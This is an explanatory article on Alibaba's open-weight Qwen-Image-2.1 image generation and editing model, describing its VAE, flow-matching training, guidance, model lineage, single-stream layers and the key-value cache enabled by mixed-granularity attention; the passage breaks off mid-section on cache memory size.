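# Qwen-Image-2.1: Alibaba's open-weight model for generating and editing images

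## What Qwen-Image-2.1 is and how such models make images

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an image model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It generates pictures from written descriptions and edits pictures that a user supplies. Alibaba's Qwen team, which also builds the company's language models, released it on 20 September 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Modell-News* the next day that the team had put the weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites where developers share models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine. Such a model is usually called "open weights", whatever its licence permits.

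The earlier open-weight Qwen image models came as separate downloads for generating and editing, but version 2.1 does both. A user can give it up to ten reference images, such as photos of a person, a jacket and a room to combine in one scene. To change only part of a picture, the user circles the area, brushes over it or supplies a separate mask. The model can also generate images with transparent backgrounds, so the subject doesn't have to be cut out afterwards. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) adds that it produces 2K images (roughly 2,000 pixels a side) in several aspect ratios, without a separate enlarging step.

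Much of the press coverage focused on a comparison with Google's Nano Banana 2.0. Alibaba's developers said that their model beats it on their internal benchmark, according to Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. The licence allows non-commercial use only, and a business needs separate permission from Alibaba. The generator, the part of the model that draws the image, has 7 billion parameters, which is small for a model said to perform this well.

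### Working on a compressed image

A square picture of 1,328 by 1,328 pixels, one of the standard formats for the first Qwen-Image in 2025, has three colour values per pixel, or about 5.3 million numbers in total. A network could in principle generate all of them directly, but most of the computation would be wasted because neighbouring pixels tend to be nearly the same. The amount of computation would also be very large. Generators of this type use attention, which relates every position in the image to every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions.

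Image models therefore work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has one half that compresses an image into this small grid of numbers and another half that turns the grid back into pixels. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), that first model's VAE shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and stores 16 values at each grid position. The picture above becomes a grid of 166 by 166 positions with about 441,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original count.

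Compression loses detail, and the loss shows first in small lettering. If the VAE cannot redraw the thin strokes of a Chinese character from the latent, the finished picture will have a smudge there, however well the generator worked. The Qwen team addressed this in 2025 by retraining only the decoding half of an existing VAE on images full of text: PDF documents, slides, posters and synthetic paragraphs. It found that this alone improved fine detail and small text.

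The next generation's VAE compresses images more, by a factor of 16 per side according to the team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). This leaves a quarter as many positions for the same picture, though each position holds more values to make up for some of the loss. The AI news site The Decoder reported in *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4* that this VAE still reconstructs standard test images better than competitors that compress less. Besides reconstructing images faithfully, a VAE must give the latent a structure that the generator can learn to produce, and a VAE that packs the numbers very efficiently can fail at that.

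To generate an image, the program first uses an encoder to convert the prompt into a long list of numbers that represent its meaning. In this family, the encoder is a vision-language model (a language model that can also take in images). The program then fills a latent with random noise. The generator takes the noisy latent and the encoder's output, and predicts how the latent should change to look a little more like a picture that fits the prompt. The program makes that change and calls the generator again. After a few dozen of these denoising steps, the noise is gone and the VAE decodes the latent into pixels.

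Because the start is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Qwen's sample code for the first model sets the random seed to 42, so a user who keeps the prompt and settings unchanged can get the same picture again.

Editing follows the same process and also starts from noise, but the generator receives the user's picture as an additional input at every step. The first Qwen-Image feeds that picture through two networks. The encoder captures what the picture shows, and the VAE preserves what it looks like in detail. An edit needs both because changing someone's hair colour, for example, requires the model to locate the hair and keep the face the same.

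### Flow matching

The generator learns to remove noise from examples in which the program has added the noise itself. Take the latent of a real training image, x_0, and a latent of pure random noise, e. Choose a number t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t e

At t = 0 this is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. At t = 0.3 the mixture is 70% image and 30% noise. As t rises, x_t moves along a straight line from the image to the noise, and its rate of change is the same at every point on the line:

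v = e − x_0

This quantity is the velocity. During training, the generator receives x_t, the value of t and the encoder's output for the image's caption, and predicts v. The training program can compute the correct value, e − x_0, because it made the mixture. It squares the difference between the prediction and this value, and adjusts the generator's parameters to reduce the average squared difference. This method is called flow matching, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* cites 2022 papers by Liu and colleagues and by Lipman and colleagues for this family of models.

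When a user asks for a new picture there is no x_0 yet. The program starts at t = 1 with noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. The simplest way to do so is the Euler step, a standard method for approximating a curve by short straight pieces. For a step of length d it is:

x_(t−d) = x_t − d × v

With 40 equal steps, d would be 1/40. Many programs use unequal steps, but the formula stays the same.

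An example with a "picture" that consists of a single number shows how this works. Say the clean value is 0.8 and the noise happens to be −0.4. The velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. With two steps, d is 0.5:

- The first step goes from −0.4 to −0.4 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.2. This is the halfway mixture of 0.8 and −0.4, as it should be.
- The second step goes from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the clean value.

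If the prediction were perfect, one step of length 1 would have reached the same place, but these models need dozens of steps.

At the start, there is no single right answer, because pure noise and the prompt "a cat on a sofa" fit an enormous number of pictures. A generator that has learned to minimize the squared error will predict the average of all of them, which is a brownish blur. Better training does not help, since the average is the best available prediction at that point.

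The single-number case can show this too. Suppose that half of all training "pictures" have the value +1 and the other half −1, and that the noise follows the usual bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here the ideal prediction has an exact formula. The best estimate of the clean value is tanh(x_t (1 − t) / t²), where tanh is a function that runs smoothly from −1 to +1, and the velocity is the difference between x_t and this estimate, divided by t. For a start at 0.6, equal Euler steps give:

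| Number of steps | Values along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.37, 0.49 | 1.00 |

A single step ends at 0, which is the average of the two possible values and a "picture" that never occurs in the training data. Two steps get about halfway to a real picture, and four steps reach +1 to two decimal places. The starting noise was slightly closer to +1, and each small step kept it closer to +1. As t fell, the ideal prediction moved from the average towards the nearer value. Similarly, in a real image, the first steps set the rough layout and the later ones fill in texture and edges.

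Each step is a complete pass through the generator's billions of parameters, so the number of steps largely determines how long a picture takes. Qwen's sample code for the first model uses 50 steps. The default for Qwen-Image-2.1 is 40, and the faster Turbo version needs 8, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). Running the base model for only 8 steps would cause the problem shown in the table. Turbo was trained further through distillation, in which a model learns to match the results of a teacher model in far fewer steps.

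### Guidance

A generator that follows its plain predictions tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. It may leave out one of the objects, or place the right ones in a generic scene. Guidance (in full, classifier-free guidance) is the common remedy. At every step the program runs the generator twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

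v = v_empty + w × (v_prompt − v_empty)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and at w = 0 the prompt has no effect. Qwen's sample code for the first Qwen-Image sets w to 4.

In the one-number example, the start was −0.4 and the prediction with the prompt was −1.2. If the prediction without the prompt is −0.9, the prompt accounts for a difference of −0.3. A guidance scale of 4 multiplies this difference to −1.2, which gives a velocity of −0.9 − 1.2 = −2.1. The first half-step then ends at 0.65 instead of 0.2. Later predictions can correct part of the overshoot but not always all of it, which is why pictures made with a very high guidance scale often have harsh contrast and garish colours. They also vary less from one random start to the next.

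This works only if the generator can make a sensible prediction without a prompt, so developers usually blank out the caption for some of the training examples. Many image programs also let the user replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt", such as "blurry, extra fingers", and the formula then pushes the picture away from those words. Qwen's sample code sets the negative prompt to a single space.

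The second prediction roughly doubles the computation. At 50 steps with guidance, the first Qwen-Image makes about 100 passes through its generator for one picture. Developers who want a faster model can try to cut the number of steps or drop the second pass at each step, and doing both saves the most time.

### Training pictures and captions

An image generator's abilities depend on the pictures it trained on and how well their captions described them. For the first Qwen-Image, the team collected billions of pairs of images and text. About 55% fell into a broad category the team called nature, which covered objects, landscapes, animals, food and anything that didn't fit elsewhere. Another 27% was design, mostly posters, slides, user interfaces and art, and 13% was pictures of people. The remaining 5% was synthetic images containing text rendered by a program, included to train the model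 further in rendering text. The team excluded images made by other AI models because it expected their visual flaws and distorted lettering to carry over.

Captions from the web are often poor, but they contain names that a captioning model may not know, such as that of a rare plant or a cartoon character. The team trained on original captions, on longer descriptions from one of its own vision-language models and on a combination of the two. For version 2.0, it also wrote captions for flowcharts and diagrams, listing the elements and the relations between them, because ordinary sentences describe such images badly.

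Training for 2.0 began with pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and moved up through 512 and 1,024 to 2,048. Small pictures take far less computation to process, so a model can train on many of them while it learns what things look like, then learn fine detail from a smaller selection at higher resolution. Editing examples were added in the second stage, still at the lowest resolution. The 2.0 generator therefore learned to generate and edit almost from the beginning, whereas a separate editing model usually starts from a finished generator. Two more rounds followed. The first used only carefully selected pictures. The second used reinforcement learning, in which other models scored the output for qualities such as beauty, portrait quality and agreement with the prompt, and the generator learned to produce pictures that scored higher.

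### The line of Qwen image models

Qwen-Image-2.1 came out a little over a year after the first model in the series. The August and September 2025 dates are from Qwen's own list of releases.

- 4 August 2025: Qwen-Image, which Alibaba Cloud described as a dense model with 20 billion parameters. Its main strength was drawing legible text, above all in Chinese.
- 18 August 2025: Qwen-Image-Edit, a separate model for changing one existing picture.
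- 22 September 2025: Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, which could combine several pictures and worked best with one to three.
- December 2025: Qwen-Image-Layered, which splits a picture into transparent layers, and Qwen-Image-2512, an update of the original. The update was meant to get rid of a "plastic" look, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new open Qwen image model aims for more natural looking results*. It came fourth in more than 10,000 blind comparisons on Alibaba's own testing platform.
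- February 2026: Qwen-Image-2.0, with 7 billion parameters and with generation and editing in one model. The weights were not public at the time, as The Decoder noted in its report on the launch. The technical report followed in May.
- 21 July 2026: Qwen-Image-3.0. It accepts prompts of up to 4,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 1,000 for version 2.0, and renders text in 12 languages.
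- 20 September 2026: Qwen-Image-2.1.
- 9 October 2026: Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo. Two days later Alibaba opened paid access over the internet to Turbo and to a Pro version, according to 杨 (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台*. These are the latest known releases in the series as of early December 2026.

Qwen-Image-2.1 appeared two months after Qwen-Image-3.0. The first digit probably marks the generation of the design, not the order of release. The July announcement presented 3.0 as the third generation of the base model, according to *阿里千问发布Qwen-Image-3.0* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Qwen-Image-2.1 has a generator the same size as that of 2.0 and, like 2.0, handles generation and editing in one model. It therefore looks like a revision of the second generation, which Alibaba continued to develop alongside the third. This is an inference from the models' size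 and design, not an explanation from Qwen.

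## The three networks inside the model

Qwen-Image-2.1 consists of an encoder, a generator and a VAE. The encoder is Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. The "7B" in news reports is the size of the generator alone, according to the specifications in *Qwen-Image-2.1* by Unsloth, which makes software for running AI models on one's own computer. The encoder and generator together have about 15 billion parameters, and the VAE adds a few hundred million if it resembles the one in version 2.0. The headline of Martindale's article, which describes a "minuscule 7B parameter model", therefore leaves out more than half of the model's parameters. The generator needs the other two networks to work, but the compressed version in Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF* contains only the generator, so users have to download the encoder and the VAE as well.

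The 20 billion parameters Qwen gave for its first image model in 2025 also covered only the generator. NVIDIA, which hosts that model, lists another 7 billion for the encoder. The complete model has therefore shrunk by 44%, from about 27 billion parameters to 15 billion, and the generator alone by 65%.

Qwen does not appear to have written a technical report for version 2.1. On the first model's Hugging Face page, Qwen linked to that model's report and asked users to cite it, but Unsloth's page for 2.1 has no heading for a report. Most of the public detail on the VAE and training comes from the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* and may not hold for 2.1.

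| | Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen-Image-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion |
| Generator | 20 billion, 60 two-stream layers | 7 billion, shared layers | 7 billion, 32 single-stream layers |
| VAE compression per side | 8 | 16 | Probably 16 |

### From a prompt to a picture

Suppose a user asks for "a market stall with a painted sign that reads FRESH FIGS". The program splits the prompt into tokens and runs them through the encoder, Qwen3-VL, which computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The program takes these vectors instead of having Qwen3-VL predict the next word of a reply, as a chat program would. Each vector also depends on the words before it, so the vector for "sign" carries the information that the sign is painted and belongs to a market stall.

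The program then fills a latent with noise, divides it into tokens too, and passes these through the generator's 32 layers together with the text vectors. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the token for the patch where the sign will be can use information from the words "FRESH FIGS". A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the outputs for the image tokens form the predicted velocity, which the program uses to take one denoising step.

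The encoder has more parameters than the generator, but the program can run it once per prompt and reuse the result, while the generator runs at every step. Unsloth recommends the default of 40 steps with guidance switched off, so a picture takes 40 passes through the generator. The VAE then turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

If the user supplies a picture to edit, version 2.0 puts it through both the encoder and the VAE, as the first Qwen-Image did. It combines the results differently, however. The program discards the encoder's vectors for the picture and uses the VAE's latent in their place:

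h = Concat(E_x, h_y)

Here E_x is the latent of the supplied picture, h_y denotes the encoder's text vectors, and Concat joins them into one sequence. The generator receives the picture's appearance directly from the VAE. Information about what the picture shows can still reach the generator through the text vectors, because the encoder processes the picture before the user's words. In the request "make the dog's collar red", for example, the vector for "dog" can contain information about the dog in the photo.

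Qwen froze the encoder's parameters while training 2.0, so the generator had to learn to use the encoder's vectors as they were. Freezing the encoder saves computation and preserves what it had already learned from language and pictures, but also prevents it from adapting to image generation.

### Single-stream and two-stream layers

The first Qwen-Image uses a two-stream design called the multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT). Each layer has one set of weights for text tokens and another for image tokens. The two kinds of token interact only in attention, where every token can use information from every other. The model has 60 such layers, according to *pipelines.architectures.qwen_image*, a documentation page from Modular, a software company that supports the model.

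A single-stream layer has one set of weights for both. The difference is easy to see in attention, which begins by multiplying each token's vector by a matrix to produce a "query", a vector that determines what information the token takes from others. In a two-stream layer, a text token a and an image token b go through different matrices:

q_a = W_text a, q_b = W_image b

In a single-stream layer, both use the same one:

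q_a = W a, q_b = W b

Sharing weights between the prompt and the picture mainly saves memory. If each of the 32 layers in version 2.1 had two sets of weights of the same size, the generator would have almost 14 billion parameters. Roughly half the weights in such a two-stream design process the prompt, yet a 200-token prompt makes up less than 5% of the sequence when the picture has about 4,000 tokens.

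Version 2.1 has 7 billion parameters instead of 20 billion, but it does at most 30% less work per image token. In the larger model, an image token passes only through the image half of each layer, so at most about 10 billion parameters process it. In version 2.1, nearly all 7 billion do. Any further reduction in computation has to come from using fewer tokens or fewer steps.

However, the same matrices now have to handle two very different kinds of input, whereas separate weights can specialize in each. Text vectors come from an already trained language model, while image tokens start as mostly noise and change at every step.

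Version 2.0 shows one problem that joint processing may cause. Qwen found that training on text and images together could produce extremely large values inside the network, which left some of its units stuck at their limits. The team responded by using SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward network in which one signal controls how much of another gets through:

h = Φ₁(x) ⊗ σ(Φ₂(x))

Φ₁ and Φ₂ are two learned linear functions of the input, ⊗ is element-by-element multiplication, and σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). If Φ₁ gives 3 and Φ₂ gives −6, the result is about −0.04, so almost none of the signal gets through. If Φ₂ gives 2 instead, the result is about 5.3.

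The team also simplified modulation, the mechanism that adjusts each layer to the amount of noise left. The usual form is h' = αh + β, where α and β depend on the noise level. Version 2.0 drops β, leaving h' = αh. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* has no measurements of either change's effect.

It is unclear whether 2.0 is still a two-stream model. Its developers call the generator an MMDiT, but they also describe a shared transformer backbone and a "unified stream" of text and image tokens. The news site The Decoder interpreted this as a single stream. If that is right, the switch to a single stream came with 2.0, and 2.1 kept it.

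The generator in Tencent's rival model, *HunyuanImage 2.1*, has both single-stream and two-stream layers, according to the model card. Qwen's report on 2.0 does not compare the designs, so it is unclear how much the sharing reduces quality, if at all.

### How much the VAE compresses

For a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, the VAE of version 2.0 produces a grid of 128 by 128 positions with 64 values each, or 1,048,576 numbers. The first Qwen-Image's VAE would produce the same total, spread across four times as many positions (256 by 256, with 16 values each).

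Qwen measured how well each VAE reconstructs a picture after compressing it. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher is better. All test pictures were 256 by 256 pixels. The general pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, and the pictures with text came from Qwen's own collection.

| VAE | Compression per side | Values per position | PSNR, general pictures | PSNR, pictures with text |
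|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 8 | 16 | 33.42 | 36.63 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 8 | 16 | 32.84 | 32.65 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 16 | 32 | 31.08 | 29.23 |
| Wan2.2 | 16 | 48 | 31.30 | 28.19 |
| Step-Video | 16 | 64 | 31.54 | 29.62 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 16 | 64 | 33.42 | 32.81 |

Version 2.0 has the best scores among the VAEs with 16-fold compression, though Wan2.2 and Step-Video are video models with a somewhat different job. It matches its predecessor on general pictures but does worse on text, where its PSNR is 32.81, compared with 36.63 for the older VAE. Those values correspond to typical errors of about 5.8 and 3.8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The newer VAE therefore reproduces lettering of the same pixel size less accurately, even though Qwen again trained it on pictures full of text.

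Shortcuts and a larger network help the VAE compress this much. The shortcuts, which have no parameters of their own, carry values past the layers that shrink the picture, so these layers do not have to preserve every detail. The compressing half of the VAE grew from 54 million parameters to 79 million, and the half that turns latents back into pixels grew from 73 million to 259 million.

Qwen added a training objective that pulls the latent towards representations of what the picture shows, so that pictures with similar content get similar latents. This makes the latent easier for the generator to learn. The team found that the pull should be strong early in training and weaker later. If it stays strong, the VAE reproduces details less well, and if it is missing at the start, the latent is harder for the generator to learn. The team left out another common objective, in which a second network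 is trained to distinguish redrawn pictures from originals, because it had almost no benefit at this scale of training. The report gives no figures for these choices either, and its only numerical test of a design decision is the comparison of VAEs.

### Picture sizes and token counts

The number of tokens depends on the VAE and on how many latent positions the program combines into one token. The first Qwen-Image combines each 2 × 2 square of positions, so a token covers 16 × 16 pixels and a 1,328 × 1,328 pixel picture has 83 × 83 = 6,889 tokens.

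If version 2.1 has the same VAE compression as 2.0 and also combines four positions into one token, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels then has 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens, compared with 128 × 128 = 16,384 if each position had its own token.

The permitted picture sizes suggest the lower number, 4,096 tokens. Unsloth tells users to choose sides divisible by 32, but sides divisible by 16 would be enough if every position were a token. This is not conclusive, because Qwen could have had another reason for the rule. At 4,096 tokens, the new model would use 40% fewer tokens than the first one to produce a much larger picture. At 16,384, attention would have to relate 16 times as many pairs of image tokens as at 4,096.

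Qwen's standard sizes for 2.1 all have 4.2 to 4.3 million pixels, about two and a half times as many as those of the first model:

| Shape | Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Tokens at 32 by 32 pixels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1328 × 1328 | 2048 × 2048 | 4,096 |
| 4:3 | 1472 × 1140 | 2400 × 1792 | 4,200 |
| 3:2 | 1584 × 1056 | 2528 × 1696 | 4,187 |
| 16:9 | 1664 × 928 | 2752 × 1536 | 4,128 |

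The upright formats 3:4, 2:3 and 9:16 have the same sizes with width and height swapped. Because of the rule about 32, the proportions are slightly off. For example, 2,752 by 1,536 is a little wider than 16:9. Users can also choose smaller pictures, and Unsloth suggests 1,024 by 1,024 for a first attempt. Unsloth's own program is limited to 2,048 pixels per side, so it can't produce the longer formats at full size.

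### The prompt enhancer of version 2.0

Version 2.0 has a fourth network, the prompt enhancer, which rewrites the user's prompt before the encoder processes it. Many users type a few words, but the generator learned from long, detailed captions, so the enhancer fills in the layout, lighting, materials and background. It is based on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, which makes it larger than the generator.

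To train the enhancer, Qwen needed pairs of short and detailed prompts. The team started with detailed picture descriptions and had a program make them worse by removing details, simplifying the style or making the wording more colloquial, in random combinations. The program also recorded each change. The enhancer learned from both the pairs and these records, which show, in reverse, how to turn a short request into a full description. For editing, where the picture already supplies most of the detail, a vision-language model summarized long instructions into short ones.

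A second round used reinforcement learning. The enhancer wrote several versions of a prompt, the image generator made a picture from each, and other models scored the pictures for beauty and consistency. Fixed rules checked the text. This trained the enhancer to write prompts that produce better pictures with this generator.

One of Qwen's examples is a request for an ink painting containing the full text of the Chinese poem "Yellow Crane Tower", but the request doesn't include the text. A language model can recall the poem and put it in the prompt, so the image generator only has to draw it. Another example is a sudoku grid with three empty cells, where the missing numbers have to be worked out before the grid is drawn. Qwen shows such pictures side by side but does not report how often the enhancer helps.

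The enhancer is known only from Qwen-Image-2.0. A user who runs 2.1 with just the encoder, generator and VAE has to write detailed prompts or get another language model to write them.

### How Qwen trained version 2.0

The training figures also apply to 2.0 alone. An update is one adjustment of the generator's parameters, based on a large batch of pictures.

| Phase | Updates | Picture sizes (pixels per side) | Pictures per update | Share of editing examples |
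|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 700,000 | 256 and 512 | 16,000 to 32,000 | 10% |
| Continued pre-training | 250,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 4,000 to 16,000 | 30% |
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 4,000 to 16,000 | 30% |

These numbers imply that the generator processed 11 to 22 billion pictures in the first phase, counting repeats, and 1 to 4 billion in the second. Fine-tuning on the best material used at most 160 million. In all three phases, Qwen left out the prompt for 10% of the examples, as guidance requires.

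Before the first phase, filters removed damaged files, duplicates, sexual content, pictures that were too small and captions that did not match their pictures. Other filters dealt with rotated pictures, captions of unsuitable length and pictures with unusually low or high amounts of information, such as blank areas or static. For the larger sizes, Qwen also filtered by sharpness, beauty and signs of heavy file compression.

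The team built a system that sorts the model's failures by likely cause. If the training data has too few examples of something, the system searches for similar material and adds it after a human check. If the model has the ability but misinterpreted the request, the correction goes to the prompt enhancer. Failures caused by reinforcement learning lead to changes in the scoring.

That scoring used three models for new pictures and two for edits. For edits, one model checked whether the generator had carried out the instruction, and the other checked whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same. A generator that changes nothing, for example, would do perfectly on the second check but fail the first. Qwen adjusted the weight of each score during training so that the generator would not improve on one score at the expense of the others. It used guidance to make the pictures for scoring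 but trained only the prediction made with the prompt, which saved much of the computation.

### Drawing text

Unsloth lists text rendering as a feature of 2.1, and Qwen's page for the Turbo version has a section on typography and posters. The prompt limit in version 2.0 was already high enough to fit the full text of a slide or poster.

All three networks affect how accurately the model draws text. The encoder has to pass on the exact wording, but language models process text in tokens that often stand for whole words, so the vector for "FIGS" doesn't necessarily represent each letter separately. The prompt doesn't describe the strokes of a Chinese character, so the generator has to learn the shapes from pictures, which is difficult for rare characters. Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1 also uses ByT5, a language model that processes text as individual bytes, which gives it more direct access to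 spelling.

For 2.0, Qwen tackled the problem mostly through training data. Special captions for slides, comics, posters and teaching material recorded the full text and its position. Qwen had already trained the first Qwen-Image on progressively harder examples, moving from pictures without text to single words and then whole paragraphs.

The larger picture size makes up for some of the detail the newer VAE loses. For a letter that fills a fiftieth of the picture's width and height, the first model's latent has about 176 numbers in a 1,328-pixel picture, while the latent of 2.0 has about 419 in a 2,048-pixel picture. Small print on a poster should therefore come out better than the test with 256-pixel pictures suggests, as long as the generator produces an accurate latent.

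One of Qwen's published prompts for 2.0 asks for a painted scroll with the whole of the "Preface to the Orchid Pavilion", a classical Chinese text of more than 300 characters. Qwen says its model made negligible errors, while Google's Nano Banana Pro repeated some passages and Alibaba's Wan2.7 Pro wrote largely unrelated text. Another prompt describes a winter street in Beijing with writing on shop signs, scrolls, a balloon, a snowman's chalkboard and the back of a delivery rider. Wan2.7 Pro got the shop signs right but put the rider's text at the bottom of the picture like a subtitle.

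Qwen selected and judged these examples itself, and the report has no error rate for text over a larger set of prompts. The examples show that 2.0 can draw several hundred characters almost correctly, but not how often it does so or whether 2.1 does it as well.

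## How the model attends to text and reference images

The generator processes the prompt, any reference images and the unfinished picture as one sequence of tokens. In the first Qwen-Image, every token could take information from every other. Version 2.1 restricts this with a scheme Qwen calls mixed-granularity attention, in which the prompt and references never take information from the unfinished picture. The program can therefore process the prompt and references once, in the first denoising step, and reuse the results in all later steps. For an edit with many references, this can remove more than two-thirds of the generator's computation.

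### Attention and masks

In every layer, the generator computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The value is the information that the token can supply to others, and the key determines which queries it matches. To update token i, the layer compares its query with the key of every token j, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

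s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and o_i is the result for token i. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of the result comes from the best-matching token.

A mask blocks some of these pairs by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. If the mask blocks the token with the score of 2, the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, as if the masked token were not in the sequence.

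Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend to (take information from) only itself and earlier tokens. The mask is needed because these models learn by predicting the next token, and would learn nothing if they already had access to it.

### Masking by token and by image

Mixed-granularity attention applies the causal mask differently to text and images. The text consists of the user's instructions and a system prefix, a standard passage that the program puts at the start. For text, the mask applies token by token, as in a language model. For images, it applies to whole chunks, so the tokens of one image can all attend to each other and to everything before that image in the sequence.

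Images need a different rule because their patches have no natural reading order. If a mask let each patch use only the patches before it, row by row, the top left patch could not use information from any other part of the picture, and the generator would have to draw a roof without information about the walls below it.

The table applies both rules to a prompt, two reference images and the target, which is the picture the generator is making. Each row shows where one group of tokens can get information.

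| | From the prompt | From reference 1 | From reference 2 | From the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Same and earlier tokens | No | No | No |
| Reference 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reference 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This assumes that the whole prompt comes first. If the program places the references between the system prefix and the instructions, the instructions can attend to the references but not the other way round. The last column is the same either way because the target comes last in the sequence.

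### Storing keys and values

Only the target image's tokens attend to the target. Reference tokens attend only to the prompt and the reference images, which don't change between denoising steps. Each reference token enters the first layer as a vector computed from the VAE's latent, which is also the same at every step. The first layer's output for that token is therefore the same at every step, and so are the outputs of the later layers, through all 32.

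In the first step, the program runs the full sequence through the generator and stores each layer's keys and values for the prompt and references. In later steps, it runs only the target's tokens. These tokens attend to the stored keys and values and to their own, which the generator recomputes at each step because the target has changed. This works only if the mask applies in every layer. If references could attend to the target in even one layer, their vectors would change with the target in all later layers.

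This store is called a key-value cache, and language models have long used one. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains that a language model with a cache computes only one new row of attention scores for each word it adds, and that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In an image generator, the cache reaches its full size in the first step and does not grow after that.

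Some language models that generate text by removing noise divide the work in a similar way. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, one part of DiffusionGemma reads the prompt into a cache under a causal mask. Another part then removes noise from a fixed-size block of text, with attention in both directions.

### The noise level

The mask keeps the target from affecting the references, but the cache is exact only if the references' modulation also stays the same at every step. The modulation factors in each layer depend on the noise level t, so if the generator applied them to the references, the references' keys and values would change from step to step.

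*Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes another image generator, which avoids this by adjusting only the image tokens to the noise level. Its text tokens also have no queries, so they never take information from anything inside the generator. Their keys and values depend only on the encoder's output, so the program can compute them once per prompt.

Another solution is to treat the reference images, which contain no noise, as having t = 0 at every step, while t for the target falls from 1 to 0. The factors for the references then stay constant. Qwen-Image-2.1 needs one of these methods, or an equivalent, for its stored keys and values to match freshly computed ones.

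Users can test whether the cache is exact by generating a picture twice with the same prompt, references and random seed, once with the cache and once with the references recomputed at each step. If the cache is exact, the two pictures should match apart from tiny rounding differences. They can run the model in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image and video models, which has supported Qwen-Image-2.1 since version 0.41.0 of 6 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

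### How much work the cache saves

Let N be the number of target tokens, R the number of tokens in the prompt and references, and S the number of denoising steps. Without a cache, the generator processes the full sequence at every step:

S(N + R)

With a cache, it processes the full sequence once and only the target after that:

(N + R) + (S − 1)N

Suppose a user supplies ten reference images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to generate a picture of 2,048 by 2,048. If each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, the references have 10,240 tokens in total and the target has 4,096. Leaving out the short prompt, the generator without a cache would process all 14,336 tokens at each of the default 40 steps, or about 573,000 in total. With a cache, it would process the reference tokens only in the first step, which reduces the total to about 174,000, or 3.3 times fewer.

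| Input, at 40 steps | R | Without cache | With cache | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 200 tokens, no references | 0.05N | 42N | 40N | 1.05 times |
| One reference as large as the target | N | 80N | 41N | 2.0 times |
| Ten references with a quarter of the target's pixels | 2.5N | 140N | 42.5N | 3.3 times |
| Ten references as large as the target | 10N | 440N | 50N | 8.8 times |

The cache makes almost no difference when a user generates a picture from text alone. Its benefit grows with the number and size of the references, and approaches a factor of 1 + R/N as the number of steps increases. The eight-step Turbo version gains somewhat less because the first step, which runs in full, is a larger share of the total work.

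After the first step, caching reduces the number of attention comparisons by the same factor as the number of tokens processed. Without a mask or cache, each step takes (N + R)² comparisons. With a cache, each step after the first takes N(N + R), because each of the N target tokens still has to be compared with all N + R keys.

The estimate leaves out the time the encoder and the VAE take, which the cache does not reduce. The program also has to read the cache from memory at each step. The user's wait in the example above will therefore fall by a factor of less than 3.3. There appear to be no published timings of Qwen-Image-2.1 with and without its cache.

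### How much memory the cache takes

*Nucleus-Image* has a formula for the size of a key-value cache, which also works for the stored tokens here:

size = 2 × L × R × H × d × b

The 2 stands for keys and values, L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parts of a layer that compute attention separately), d the length of each head's vectors and b the number of bytes per value.

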